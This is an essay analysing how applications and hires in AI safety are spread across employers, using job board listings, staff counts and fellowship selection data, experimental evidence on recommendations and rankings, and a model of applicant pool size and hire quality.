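Squaring gives larger shares more weight, so the largest employer contributes 0.36 of the 0.415. The index would be 0.20 if all five employers had equal shares and 1 if one employer had everything. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized employers that would produce the same figure, which here is about 2.4.

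The index can never fall below 1 divided by the number of employers, so a small sample will look concentrated even if its jobs are spread evenly across employers. The index also can't exceed the largest employer's share, so that share gives an upper limit even when the other shares are unknown.

Both measures depend on what counts as one employer. In urlscan's copy of the 80,000 Hours board from June 2024, the United States government had 55 of the 897 listings, Anthropic had 39, the British government 21 and OpenAI 16. But US government departments do their own hiring, and if each counted separately, Anthropic might well come first. The four together had about 15% of the listings, which covered every cause on the board, not just AI.

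### The spread of listings

The best data on listings come from the 80,000 Hours job board, which carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. 80,000 Hours shared the data with an outside researcher, who sorted some of the employers into types using simple rules, such as whether the name contained "university" or "college".

| Type of employer | Postings | Share of total |
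|---|---|---|
| Six AI companies | 645 | 18% |
| Nongovernmental organisations (53 of them) | 440 | 12% |
| Public institutions | 386 | 11% |
| Universities and colleges | 229 | 6% |
| Not classified | 1,954 | 53% |

The six companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The table shows more postings from AI companies than from nonprofits, but more than half of the postings aren't in any category. 80,000 Hours, using its own categories, found that nonprofits posted the most AI jobs over 2023 and 2024 combined. Both findings could be right, since many of the unclassified employers may be nonprofits that the researcher didn't recognise.

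Anthropic had the most postings, with 253 (6.9% of the total), followed by the UK's AI Security Institute with 215 (5.9%). Together they accounted for about one posting in eight. The other 538 organisations averaged about six postings each over the three years.

The researcher didn't calculate an index, but these figures give a range. If no employer had more postings than Anthropic, the index was at most 0.07. If all the employers other than Anthropic and the institute had posted equally often, it would have been about 0.01. The listings were therefore about as concentrated as if between 14 and 100 employers had each posted the same number of jobs, and far less concentrated than if three companies had posted them all.

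Readers may not notice the variety of employers, though, because the average employer outside the top two had a job on the board about twice a year, while Anthropic posted more than forty times as often.

The six AI companies' share of postings also varied widely by profession. This comparison uses the board's skill tags, and a posting can have more than one.

| Skill | Postings | At the six AI companies | Their share |
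|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 683 | 314 | 46% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 253 | 33% |
| Research | 1,571 | 239 | 15% |
| Policy | 890 | 90 | 10% |
| Operations | 702 | 42 | 6% |

Six companies had nearly half of the jobs listed under security, and Anthropic alone had about 17%. The six companies had only a small share of the policy jobs, and the AI Security Institute, with 84, had almost as many as all six combined. The companies' share of software jobs was in between, and together with the institute, which had 71, they had 43% of them.

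Leadership jobs were less concentrated. The researcher found 349 postings with words such as "director", "head" or "chief" in the title, at 142 organisations. More than half were tagged as management and fewer than 9% as research. An experienced manager could therefore have found suitable jobs at many organisations, even though employers fill many senior posts without advertising them.

Postings don't correspond exactly to jobs. An employer might post a vacancy twice when it can't fill it, or advertise once for several identical positions, and the data include some general invitations to express interest. The researcher thought none of this was likely to change the results much. But big companies probably advertise once for several positions more often than small ones do, so Anthropic's share of actual jobs may have been higher than 6.9%.

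### How the listings have changed

The number of AI roles added to the board each month rose throughout 2023 and then levelled off, averaging 63 in 2023 and 105 in 2024. If the 3,654 postings were chosen in roughly the same way, the board must have added about 120 a month between January 2025 and early March 2026. Most of the growth up to 2024 was in jobs for people with one to nine years of experience.

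80,000 Hours also noticed that safety-relevant postings fell at OpenAI and rose at Google DeepMind over the year to early 2025. In mid-2024, its editors had restricted OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work, which contributed to the fall. Listing counts depend on both what employers advertise and what editors accept, so a fall in one company's share could come from either.

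An employer's share of listings can change even when the employer and the editors' opinion of it stay the same. When 80,000 Hours narrowed its board in July 2026, every AI employer's share of the whole board went up, so Anthropic's would have risen even if it had posted no extra jobs. The change didn't affect Anthropic's share of the AI listings, which is a better guide to the choices facing someone who already wants to work on AI safety.

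AIS Hiring Snapshot, a small project, counted vacancies directly from the recruitment systems of eight safety organisations, so its figures don't depend on what job board editors chose to list. Its paper *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) reports 69 open roles on 17 June 2026. According to the project's *Coverage roster*, 24 were at Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models), 15 at the Center for AI Safety and 12 at Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour). The AI Security Institute had six, Epoch AI five, METR three, and BlueDot Impact and Eleos AI two each.

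The top three had 74% of these roles, and the index comes to 0.21. That looks much more concentrated than the board, but with only eight employers the index couldn't have been lower than 0.125. The project excluded Anthropic because most of its jobs aren't safety work, and it hadn't yet added several organisations, including Redwood Research and GovAI, that don't publish vacancies in a form its software could read. So we can't infer much about the whole field from 0.21. Still, the data show that a few fast-growing organisations can have most of the openings in a given month, even when all the employers are fairly small.

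Only 6% of the roles in the snapshot, or about four of the 69, were open to people early in their careers. Almost half had an explicitly senior title. Only 11 stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median for those was four. New graduates looking at these eight employers that day would all have had the same four or so jobs to apply for, so applications from beginners could be very concentrated even though the full list of vacancies looks varied.

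### Where safety staff already work

Listings favour employers that are growing or that lose staff often. A stable organisation with fifty employees might not advertise for a year. Comparing employers' share of listings with their share of the field's existing jobs would help show whether the board gives a few of them too much space.

One researcher counted about 1,100 full-time AI safety staff in September 2025, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical list had 68 active organisations. The largest were the AI Security Institute, with 50 people, and Anthropic and Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short research competitions, with 40 each. METR had 31, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The concentration index for the technical list is about 0.03, the same as for around thirty employers of equal size.

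A later estimate for four AI companies is very different. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) gave a rough estimate of how many people there focus on safety. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her total as about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The summary also includes reported figures of around 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, which would leave about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

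The 2025 count included 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 20 of them in non-technical work, and excluded xAI. Olson's figure is more than three and a half times as high. The companies were growing, but their safety teams are unlikely to have more than tripled in six months.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each count includes. The 2025 researcher looked for teams working full-time on technical safety or on understanding how models work, and estimated their size partly from the research they published. That would miss many people whose work doesn't lead to papers, and the researcher accepted that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be too low. Olson's definition of safety work is unclear. As Mentat points out, alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs, and a total could include any or all of them. About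 two-thirds of the gap is at OpenAI, which had 25 people in the earlier count and about 200 in the later one. Close to a billion people use the four companies' models, so OpenAI probably needs many staff to stop misuse, and whether they count as AI safety staff depends largely on the definition.

The choice greatly affects how concentrated the field looks. On the 2025 figures, the big AI companies employ about 9% of the field's staff. If Olson's 373 replace the 105 and nothing else changes, the companies' share rises to 27%, with OpenAI alone at about 15%. All these shares would be lower if the 2025 count had included more university researchers. Several readers complained that the count left out people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations.

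The six AI companies account for 18% of the board's AI listings, which falls between these two figures. That is about twice their share of the workforce if safety work is defined narrowly, but less than their share if it is defined broadly. The second comparison may be fairer because the board's own definition is fairly broad, with almost half of its listings at these companies in information security. The data don't show that the editors list frontier company jobs out of proportion to the work that exists there.

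### Applicants per job

Most information about applicant numbers comes from people who mention them in passing. In *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, Siobhan Ball (2025) described applying for about 25 jobs at organisations connected with effective altruism since January 2025. Every job attracted hundreds of candidates, usually 300 to 400, and one at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, attracted more than 1,200. The jobs were in several causes, and Ball was looking for work in areas such as communications, so the numbers may not apply to specialised AI safety jobs.

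An 80,000 Hours employee replied in the same discussion that a recent hiring round for an adviser had drawn about 500 applicants, which the employee thought was the organisation's record. Five other rounds the employee had run there drew 110, 91, 137, 112 and 107. The adviser job had 47% of the applicants across the six rounds. Applicants can evidently concentrate on one vacancy at a single employer, so an employer's fame can't fully explain the concentration.

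Application totals also include people who had no real chance of being hired. One commenter was sure that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications to Open Philanthropy were automated or made with almost no effort. Ball agreed that some would be, but thought plenty of good candidates would remain. Nobody in the discussion had access to the applications.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of writing about hiring in the field, suggests that a job can attract many applicants and still be hard to fill. According to the review, many openings for generalists seem to draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The evidence for this is anecdotal, according to the review itself. But if this is true, the number of applicants is a poor guide to how much competition a well-qualified person will face.

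### Can all the listed jobs be crowded?

The same 80,000 Hours employee doubted that Ball's experience was typical. The board listed 715 jobs at the time, and perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves part of effective altruism. Even if a very high proportion of them were looking for work, they couldn't supply hundreds of applicants for every job.

Some of the 715 jobs must have had few or no applicants from within the movement. Giving each job 300 applicants would take 214,500 applications. If all 10,000 people were looking for work, each would have to send about 21 applications, and if only a tenth were, each would have to send more than 200.

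Ball answered that the hundreds of applicants weren't all from effective altruism. Many people who would never call themselves effective altruists read career advice from 80,000 Hours, and many more see the same vacancies on LinkedIn. This is a good reply, because employers have to read every application wherever it comes from. It means the size of the movement doesn't limit the number of applicants.

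The board's own traffic is a better guide. In 2024 the average vacancy received 175 clicks, so the board could have supplied at most 175 applicants per vacancy on average. At the general rates of 9 to 24 applications per 100 clicks, it would have supplied about 16 to 42. A job with 400 applicants must have been much more popular than average or have found most of its applicants elsewhere. Both were probably true of the jobs Ball applied for.

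Clicks give some evidence of how crowded AI jobs were. 80,000 Hours told potential donors that its board had sent about 240,000 clicks to AI safety and policy roles in 2024. These roles made up about 23% of the vacancies and received 25% of the year's clicks. The average AI role received roughly 190 clicks, compared with about 170 for the average role in other fields.

This is surprisingly even, given that about 88% of users since the 2025 change of strategy had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI. The 240,000 may not include the last weeks of 2024, and the audience may have changed a lot once 80,000 Hours began to talk mainly about AI. But in 2024, at least, the board's readers were still paying attention to jobs outside AI. If applications were concentrated, it was more likely on particular vacancies or employers within each field.

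Some employers have to advertise again because they can't find the right person. Animal Advocacy Careers, the specialist board for animal welfare, published about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. A staff member told Ball that employers had reposted 18% of the roughly 380 jobs the board considered most important, against 2.5% of the others. Nobody has published a similar figure for AI safety. One would be useful because boards can count reposted vacancies without asking employers for anything.

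### Fellowships

Data on applicants to training fellowships are better, partly because the programmes often publish how selective they are. Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and a few receive thousands of applications for each cohort. The review projects that these programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice the workforce in the 2025 count.

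If every programme accepted 3% of applications, 2,000 places would mean about 67,000 applications. The real total is probably lower, because some programmes are easier to get into. The number of people is lower still, because someone who applies to ten fellowships is counted ten times. If each fellowship gave that person a 3% chance and the decisions were unrelated, the chance of at least one offer would be about 26%. In practice the decisions are related because programmes look for similar things, so strong applicants have a much higher chance than this and weak applicants a much lower one.

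The most detailed figures come from MATS, whose *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. A language model first screened out people who clearly didn't meet a minimum standard, which left 1,991. Language models then scored the rest on research skills, technical ability and other qualities, and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors invited 519 of them to an interview or a test, and ranked 189. Of those 189, 126 received offers (5.7% of all 2,203 applicants) and 63 went on a waiting list.

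Only about 10% of MATS applicants failed the first screen. This is some evidence against assuming that most people in a large applicant pool aren't serious, though MATS's fairly long application may put off people who would send the same CV anywhere.

MATS also reports which research tracks applicants chose, the closest thing to a published breakdown of where people in this field apply. Applicants could pick more than one track, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

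| Track | Applicants | Offers | Offers per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 6.4 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 5.2 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 3.8 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 5.4 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 2.2 |

About three-quarters of the applicants chose empirical research, meaning experiments on AI models. They also had the best chance of an offer, presumably because most of the mentors were in that track. The track with the fewest applicants had the lowest success rate. Choosing a less popular track to avoid competition would therefore have been a mistake, unless the applicant was much better suited to it.

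Among programmes, too, getting a large share of the applications doesn't make one the hardest to get into. The first Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, a three-month programme in Cape Town, took ten people and accepted about 1 in 100 applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. That implies around 1,000 applications. The far better-known MATS had about twice as many applicants but made more than twelve times as many offers. Steering applicants towards less famous programmes would therefore help only if those programmes had places to fill. Some do, since *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Presumably they are limited by how many applicants their staff think are good enough.

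None of this shows how applications are distributed across employers. Calculating that would require the number of applicants for every vacancy over the same period, including those that attracted few applicants. Each employer has its own numbers, but no board has collected and published them. No board has published clicks by employer either, though it could do so from data it already has. For now, the idea that a few famous organisations receive most of the applications is a reasonable guess based on a handful of striking examples.

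### Known placements

80,000 Hours knew of 142 placements for 2024 and, by the middle of 2025, another 40 for 2025. The board produced about 3 placements for every 100 vacancies in 2024 if only the known ones are counted, or about 8 if the true total was three times as high, at 426. The known total has kept rising as employers report more hires, and a later survey of employers found about 181 new placements.

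80,000 Hours has broken down the placements from 2018 to 2024 by organisation, but published the table only as an image. In the text of its appeal to donors, it names some of the employers without giving numbers. They are GovAI (which studies AI policy), the research nonprofits Redwood Research and METR, Constellation (which runs a shared workspace and fellowships for safety researchers), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. So the board has led to jobs at both frontier companies and much smaller organisations, but the names don't show which group hired more people.

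Even exact counts for each employer would leave a lot of uncertainty, because so many placements may be missing. Suppose 30 of the 142 known placements in 2024 were at one company, a share of 21%. If there were really 426 placements, the company's true share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the missing placements were there, to 74%, if all of them were. The true share would almost certainly be nearer the middle of that range, but there is no reason to expect the missing placements to follow the same pattern as the known ones. Employers that know the 80,000 Hours staff well are probably more likely to tell them about a hire, which would make placements look more concentrated at familiar organisations than they really were.

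The figures also include fellowships, contract work, volunteering and scholarships, and 80,000 Hours names MATS and the Horizon Fellowship among the placements it is especially pleased with. A programme that takes more than a hundred people at a time could look like one of the largest employers in the field, even though its fellows soon leave for jobs elsewhere. If ten people found MATS through the board, the table would show ten placements at MATS, whether they then went to ten different organisations or all went to Anthropic.

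## Do the boards cause the concentration?

Nobody has published how many applications each employer receives, so it isn't certain that a few employers get most of them. If they do, the boards are one possible cause, but several others would remain even if every board closed.

### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that some employers have more jobs. Anthropic has posted more AI vacancies on the 80,000 Hours board than any other employer. If every vacancy drew the same number of applicants, Anthropic would still receive the most applications, and each employer's share of applications would match its share of vacancies. In 80,000 Hours' own hiring rounds, however, some vacancies drew more applicants than others.

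Frontier AI companies also pay well and are often in the news. If that is what attracts people, these companies should get more applicants per vacancy than other employers, even among people who have never seen a curated board. Taking OpenAI's jobs off every board would then make little difference to the number of people who apply there.

Many people find jobs through friends, former colleagues and training programmes. In its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours cites a 2024 survey of the EA movement in which 34% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as one of the largest influences on their ability to do good. Only personal connections ranked higher. The question wasn't specifically about finding jobs, but the answers suggest that contacts matter a lot in this community. Contacts would probably concentrate hires more than they concentrate applications. For example, a researcher at an AI company who mentors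 a fellow can recommend them for a job there, and the company may then choose them over 400 applicants it doesn't know.

80,000 Hours provides some of these contacts through a headhunting team that sends employers lists of candidates. 80,000 Hours says the team decided in late 2025 that a few excellent searches for top organisations were worth more than many good ones. In the last quarter of that year, hiring managers contacted 647 people they hadn't known about before the team suggested them. So 80,000 Hours could be concentrating hires at its favourite employers through headhunting, even if its job board isn't.

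The boards could add to the concentration by leaving some employers out, highlighting others and putting some vacancies near the top. If they do, the number of applications an employer receives should change when the boards change how they list it. The effect should be smallest for OpenAI, because almost anyone capable of useful safety research has already heard of it, and largest for small, little-known nonprofits. Listings could still affect applications to famous companies, though, because someone who knows about OpenAI but has doubts about working there might take a listing as encouragement.

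### A survey of 91 employers

The best evidence of the board's influence comes from employers. 80,000 Hours asked 91 organisations how useful the board was for finding candidates and learned of about 181 new placements. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who had applied through the board made up about 20.8% of the top candidates.

That is a large share for one website. Unlike click counts, it also shows that the board reaches people employers want to hire. But nearly four-fifths of the top candidates came by other routes, so the board is unlikely to be the main reason strong candidates go to some of these employers and not others.

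The overall figure could also hide differences between employers. If board users were, say, 40% of the top candidates at small nonprofits and 2% at the AI companies, the board was spreading people out. The reverse would suggest that it was concentrating them. 80,000 Hours hasn't published the answers by employer, named the 45 organisations or explained whether the 20.8% gives large companies more weight than small ones. Employers that like the board may also have been more willing to answer in detail.

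The 20.8% figure is also not the board's share of all applications. The board's users must make up more than 20.8% of applications if they are weaker than other applicants on average, and less than that if they are stronger. Employers reported getting more weak candidates from the board than in 2024, although their median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10.

It is harder to tell what would have happened without the board. Someone who found a job there might have seen it on LinkedIn a day later, but the employer would still credit the board. The board can also get too little credit. A reader might discover METR through the board, apply on METR's own site six months later and never mention the board.

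80,000 Hours uses a stricter test for its headhunting. In the first half of 2025, it counted 15 cases in which an employer hired someone who hadn't applied by another route and whom the employer wasn't otherwise considering. The team had run 491 searches since 2023 and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference. The same test would be harder to apply to the job board, because headhunters know whom they suggested, while most of the board's readers are anonymous.

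### Applications that would have happened anyway

A French experiment shows that crediting a recommendation with every application that follows it can be misleading. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) worked with La Bonne Boîte, a French public employment service website that predicts which firms are likely to hire, whether or not they have advertised a job. In late 2019, the researchers emailed links to particular firms to two-thirds of a group of about 800,000 unemployed people. They chose the firms from about 40,000 workplaces by weighted lottery, so they could compare similar people who did and didn't receive a particular firm's name.

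In a follow-up survey, people who got the emails reported contacting 7.3% of the firms recommended to them. The researchers estimated that they would have contacted 6.2% without the emails, so the emails caused only about one in seven of these contacts. Even people who hadn't clicked any of the links contacted 6% of the recommended firms.

The researchers estimated the 6.2% from hires because they couldn't observe it directly. Recommending a firm to someone raised that person's chance of being hired there by 18%, from about 0.042% to 0.049%. About one in 143 applications to recommended firms succeeded. Dividing the increase in hires by that success rate gives roughly one extra application for every 100 recommendations. The estimate assumes that the extra applications were as likely to succeed as the others, and it relies on a survey that only 26% of people answered.

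If the job board caused the same proportion of the applications credited to it, it would have been responsible for about 3% of the top candidates in the employer survey, not 20.8%. I would not treat the 3% figure as an estimate for AI safety.

The French emails were unsolicited, and many of the firms were obvious places to apply. Someone who visits a job board is already looking, and may find an employer they had never heard of. But AI safety is a small field, so a determined engineer could check the vacancy pages of all 68 technical organisations in the 2025 staff count within a day or two, and might find most of the jobs without a board.

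The French project also suggests that employers benefit from being visible. *Directing job search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2020), an early draft, reported that workplaces advertised on the site made 4% more permanent hires. A small nonprofit might gain more than that from a good position on a job board, since it starts with little publicity.

### When many people get the same advice

Small changes in each reader's behaviour can add up when a board gives thousands of people the same advice. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 92,098 unemployed people in Denmark, who had to log in to a government website at least once a week. Some saw the number of vacancies in the occupations they had chosen, some saw suggestions for related occupations, and some saw both. A control group saw only general information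 about the site.

The researchers also varied the share of job-seekers who got advice in each of Denmark's 98 municipalities. The share was zero in 10 municipalities, about 60% in 44, and about 90% in the other 44. Because people look for work across municipal borders, the researchers then calculated this share for each municipality and its neighbours combined.

Where that share was below half, people who saw either the vacancy numbers or the suggestions worked and earned 8.5% to 9.5% more over the following year. Where it was above three-quarters, the gains disappeared, and the people who received advice were applying for the same occupations. The control group wasn't harmed, and may have benefited slightly because the others looked elsewhere.

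This came from small changes in behaviour. People who saw only the suggested occupations sent about 27.1% of their applications to such occupations, compared with 26.5% in the control group. A simple comparison of everyone who got advice with everyone who didn't would have shown modest effects but not the crowding.

AI safety may be more like the municipalities where nearly everyone got advice, because many serious candidates probably read the same board. But the Danish advice was about occupations, not employers, and AI safety jobs are specialised enough to limit some of the crowding. A policy analyst won't apply for a job running computer clusters, however prominently the board displays it. Crowding is more likely among people with similar skills, such as machine learning graduates who all see the same few research jobs.

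### Rankings, popularity and the top of the list

The best-known experiment on how lists create winners is Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. In it, 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown pop songs and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, to compare how popular the same songs became across them.

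Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid, and the inequality grew. Different songs also did well in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

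False popularity can have a similar effect. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, that reversed the popularity shown for the songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A job board could do the same for employers if it ranked vacancies by clicks. The jobs at the top would get more clicks, which would keep them at the top. 80,000 Hours' published formulas avoid this by using editors' ratings and the age of the listing. The loop could still occur in a weaker form if staff choose between ranking algorithms by how many clicks each produces, or if editors give higher ratings to employers whose jobs have been popular.

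Unlike a song, which any number of people can download, a job can go to only one person, so popularity can put applicants off. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* describes several large experiments on an online job platform. When job-seekers could see which vacancies had few or no applicants, applications to those vacancies rose by 0.9% to 6.4%. The effect was small, but it was the opposite of the one in the song experiments. Showing applicant numbers might therefore spread people out in AI safety too, although some readers would probably take a large number as a sign of a good employer.

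Position in a list matters even when readers have no information about popularity. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, studied the weekly list of new papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. The order was effectively random, yet readers were about 30% more likely to view and download the first paper, and later authors were about 30% more likely to cite it. The researchers attributed this to busy people skimming the first few items.

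On a job board, an effect of that size would be fairly modest. If the editors added 22 equally attractive roles in a day, each would normally get about 4.5% of the clicks, and a 30% advantage would raise the first role's share to about 5.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of a long board could be much bigger, because many visitors never reach the bottom. But this could explain a large concentration of applications only if the same employer were repeatedly near the top.

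### How a board could spread applicants out

A board can send more people to Anthropic than to any other employer and still make applications less concentrated than they would be without it.

Let *s* be an employer's share of the applications that people would send without the board, and *t* its share of the extra applications that the board causes. If the extra applications are a fraction *b* of the new total, then:

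employer's share with the board = (1 − *b*) × *s* + *b* × *t*

The employer's share of applications rises only if its share of the extra applications the board causes (*t*) is greater than the share it would get without the board (*s*). Suppose a famous company would get 30% of applications without the board, and the board causes a fifth of the total. If the company gets 10% of those extra applications, its share falls to 26%. If it gets half of them, its share rises to 34%. The formula leaves out applications that the board diverts from one employer to another.

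The same calculation for top candidates shows why the counterfactual matters so much. If the board was really responsible for 20.8% of them, the company's share could be from 24% to 45%, depending on where those candidates went. If the board was responsible for only 3%, the range would be 29% to 32%, so the board could hardly cause much concentration.

Nobody has published *t* for any employer, but the listings give some reason to think it is fairly low for the famous ones. Anthropic had 6.9% of the board's AI postings, so if readers applied evenly across the listings, the board would reduce Anthropic's share of applications unless that share was already below 7%. Readers almost certainly don't apply evenly, but they do see jobs from hundreds of organisations, and few newcomers to the field could name twenty.

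The French experiment gives another reason to think that information could spread applicants across more employers. Applications to firms with above-average predicted hiring succeeded more than three times as often as applications to other firms, but job-seekers who didn't get the emails were only slightly more likely to apply to those firms. They evidently didn't know where their chances were best. AI safety applicants may know even less about a nonprofit that started last year.

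Small employers could gain a lot from a few extra applicants. If the board sent 40 more applicants to an unknown nonprofit that would otherwise get 20, the nonprofit's total would triple. The same 40 would add 2% at a company with 2,000. But a similar nonprofit that the editors had missed would still have 20. The board may therefore narrow the gap between famous companies and the smaller employers it lists, while widening the gap between those smaller employers and the ones it leaves out. Overall measures of concentration would mostly reflect the first effect, because they give large employers the most weight.

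### A test that could settle it

80,000 Hours could learn about its effect on applications from a change it made in July 2026, when it dropped senior jobs in three fields but kept junior ones. Employers in those fields could compare applications for both kinds of job before and after the change. If applications for senior jobs fell sharply and those for junior jobs didn't, the board had probably been causing many of the senior applications. Other boards still carry some of the senior jobs, so the comparison could understate the effect, and the result might not apply to AI employers.

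A randomised experiment would be more convincing. The editors could approve vacancies as usual, then use a lottery to decide which ones appear near the top. They would run separate lotteries for famous and little-known employers, because the rival explanations predict different effects for the two groups. The researchers who studied the list of economics papers suggested on the economics website VoxEU that its order be randomised to remove the advantage of being first. Randomising the order of a job board would also measure that advantage.

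The main outcome would be the total number of applications for each vacancy, taken from the employer's own records and including those from people who never used the board. People who would have applied anyway would be in both groups and cancel out in the comparison. This avoids asking applicants where they found the job, which they may not remember. Clicks would be easier to count, but couldn't show whether the board caused extra applications.

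The experiment would have to be large, because application numbers vary so much. Suppose vacancies get 100 applications on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 150, and a place near the top adds 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 880 vacancies in each group. At roughly 120 AI vacancies a month, the experiment would take about 15 months. If researchers could use each employer's past application numbers to halve the unexplained variation, to a standard deviation of 75, they would need only about 220 vacancies per group and less than four months.

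Comparing individual vacancies can seriously mislead because a job that gains applications may take them from another. If one job moves up the list and gains ten applications while another loses ten, the difference between them is 20, even though the total hasn't changed. The Danish researchers dealt with a similar problem by varying the share of people who got advice in each area. 80,000 Hours could randomly choose whether to list famous employers first, list little-known employers first or keep the usual order for each fortnight. Researchers could then compare how applications were distributed across all the employers in each period.

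The editors could also test what happens when the board leaves a job out altogether, which changing the order wouldn't reveal. They could use a lottery again to choose which vacancies to publish immediately and which to hold back for a week, then compare the applications each group received that week. They would have to exclude jobs whose deadlines are too soon and ask the boards that copy their listings to wait as well.

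Researchers would also need a count of openings that didn't depend on the editors' choices, which they could get by extending *AIS Hiring Snapshot* to more organisations. They could then check whether an employer with 7% of the openings also got about 7% of the applications. A short question on application forms about referrals and past fellowships would help test the remaining explanation. If the famous employers' share of applications stayed the same regardless of the order in which jobs appeared and when they were listed, the cause would almost certainly be something other than the board.

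## When is it harmful for many people to apply to the same employers?

Having many people apply to the same employer is harmful if some of them would have been more useful in another employer's smaller pool, or if the time and effort spent on the extra applications outweigh any improvement in who gets hired. A large number of applicants doesn't by itself show either. A company is probably better off with 1,000 applicants for a job than with 500, and little is lost if the other 500 had nothing better to apply for.

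### The case for a large pool

The more people an employer considers, the better the best of them is likely to be. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a spreadsheet model and found that this benefit depends on how much applicants differ in ability. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, then once there are 100 applicants, each new one adds only slightly to the quality of the best. The gap between the best two settles at about 0.3 standard deviations, so an employer that loses its first choice can hire someone only modestly worse.

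Under a log-normal distribution, a few people can be many times better than the rest, as with incomes or academic citations. The thousandth applicant could then be almost as useful as the hundredth, and the favourite stands out more as the pool grows. 80,000 Hours suspected that performance in the hardest creative work, such as academic research, follows this pattern, but was very unsure. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* pointed out that a log-normal distribution with low variance is practically indistinguishable from a normal one, so performance could be log-normal without a few people being far better than the rest.

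Some employers believe there is a large gap in value between their first and second choices for a job. In a 2024 survey cited in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, people at a forum for EA leaders put the median gap at $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. Siobhan Ball, who started the discussion, gave these figures little weight because, she said, they came from seven people. Another commenter doubted that employers can identify their best candidate so reliably, since different test questions might have produced a different winner.

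Large pools also help when a job needs an unusual combination of skills. If one applicant in 200 has that combination, the chance that a pool includes at least one such person is 5% with 10 applicants, 39% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. Recruiters can't always find these people on their own lists. In an August 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours said that roughly half the people hired in its headhunting searches had never been in its database.

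### Ten, a hundred and a thousand applicants

Suppose that applicants' quality, meaning how well they would do the job, follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected quality of the best applicant is then 1.54 in a pool of 10 and 2.51 in a pool of 100, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For larger pools, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for a pool of *n* people:

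expected maximum ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)^4

Employers can't observe applicants' quality directly, so they hire whoever scores highest on their forms, tests and interviews. If those scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the person hired will on average be half as many standard deviations above the mean in quality as in score.

| Applicants | Expected top score | Expected quality of the hire |
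|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 910 | 3.21 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Suppose a famous company has 1,000 applicants, a small nonprofit has 10, and 90 people switch from the company to the nonprofit. The expected quality of the company's hire falls by about 0.01 standard deviations, and that of the nonprofit's hire rises by about 0.48. The gain is roughly 35 times the loss. Leaving the 90 people where they were would be better only if the same improvement in a hire mattered more than 35 times as much at the company.

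The result doesn't depend much on the bell curve. If quality is log-normal instead (*e* raised to the power of each person's original quality), the nonprofit still gains about 20 times what the company loses. Large differences in ability therefore give the nonprofit a stronger reason to want a hundred applicants than they give the company to want a thousand.

The number of people hired matters more. If the company is filling 20 identical jobs from its 1,000 applicants, losing 90 of them lowers the quality of each hire by only about 0.02, but over the 20 jobs that adds up to about 0.35, nearly as much as the nonprofit gains. A big employer can therefore look more crowded than it is when judged by its total number of applicants. MATS had 2,203 applicants, but that was only about 17 for each offer.

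The calculation also assumes that the people who switch stop applying to the company. Many could apply to both. The nonprofit would then gain, and the company would lose nothing unless both wanted to hire the same person. Crowding does the most harm when people have time for only a few serious applications and send them all to well-known employers.

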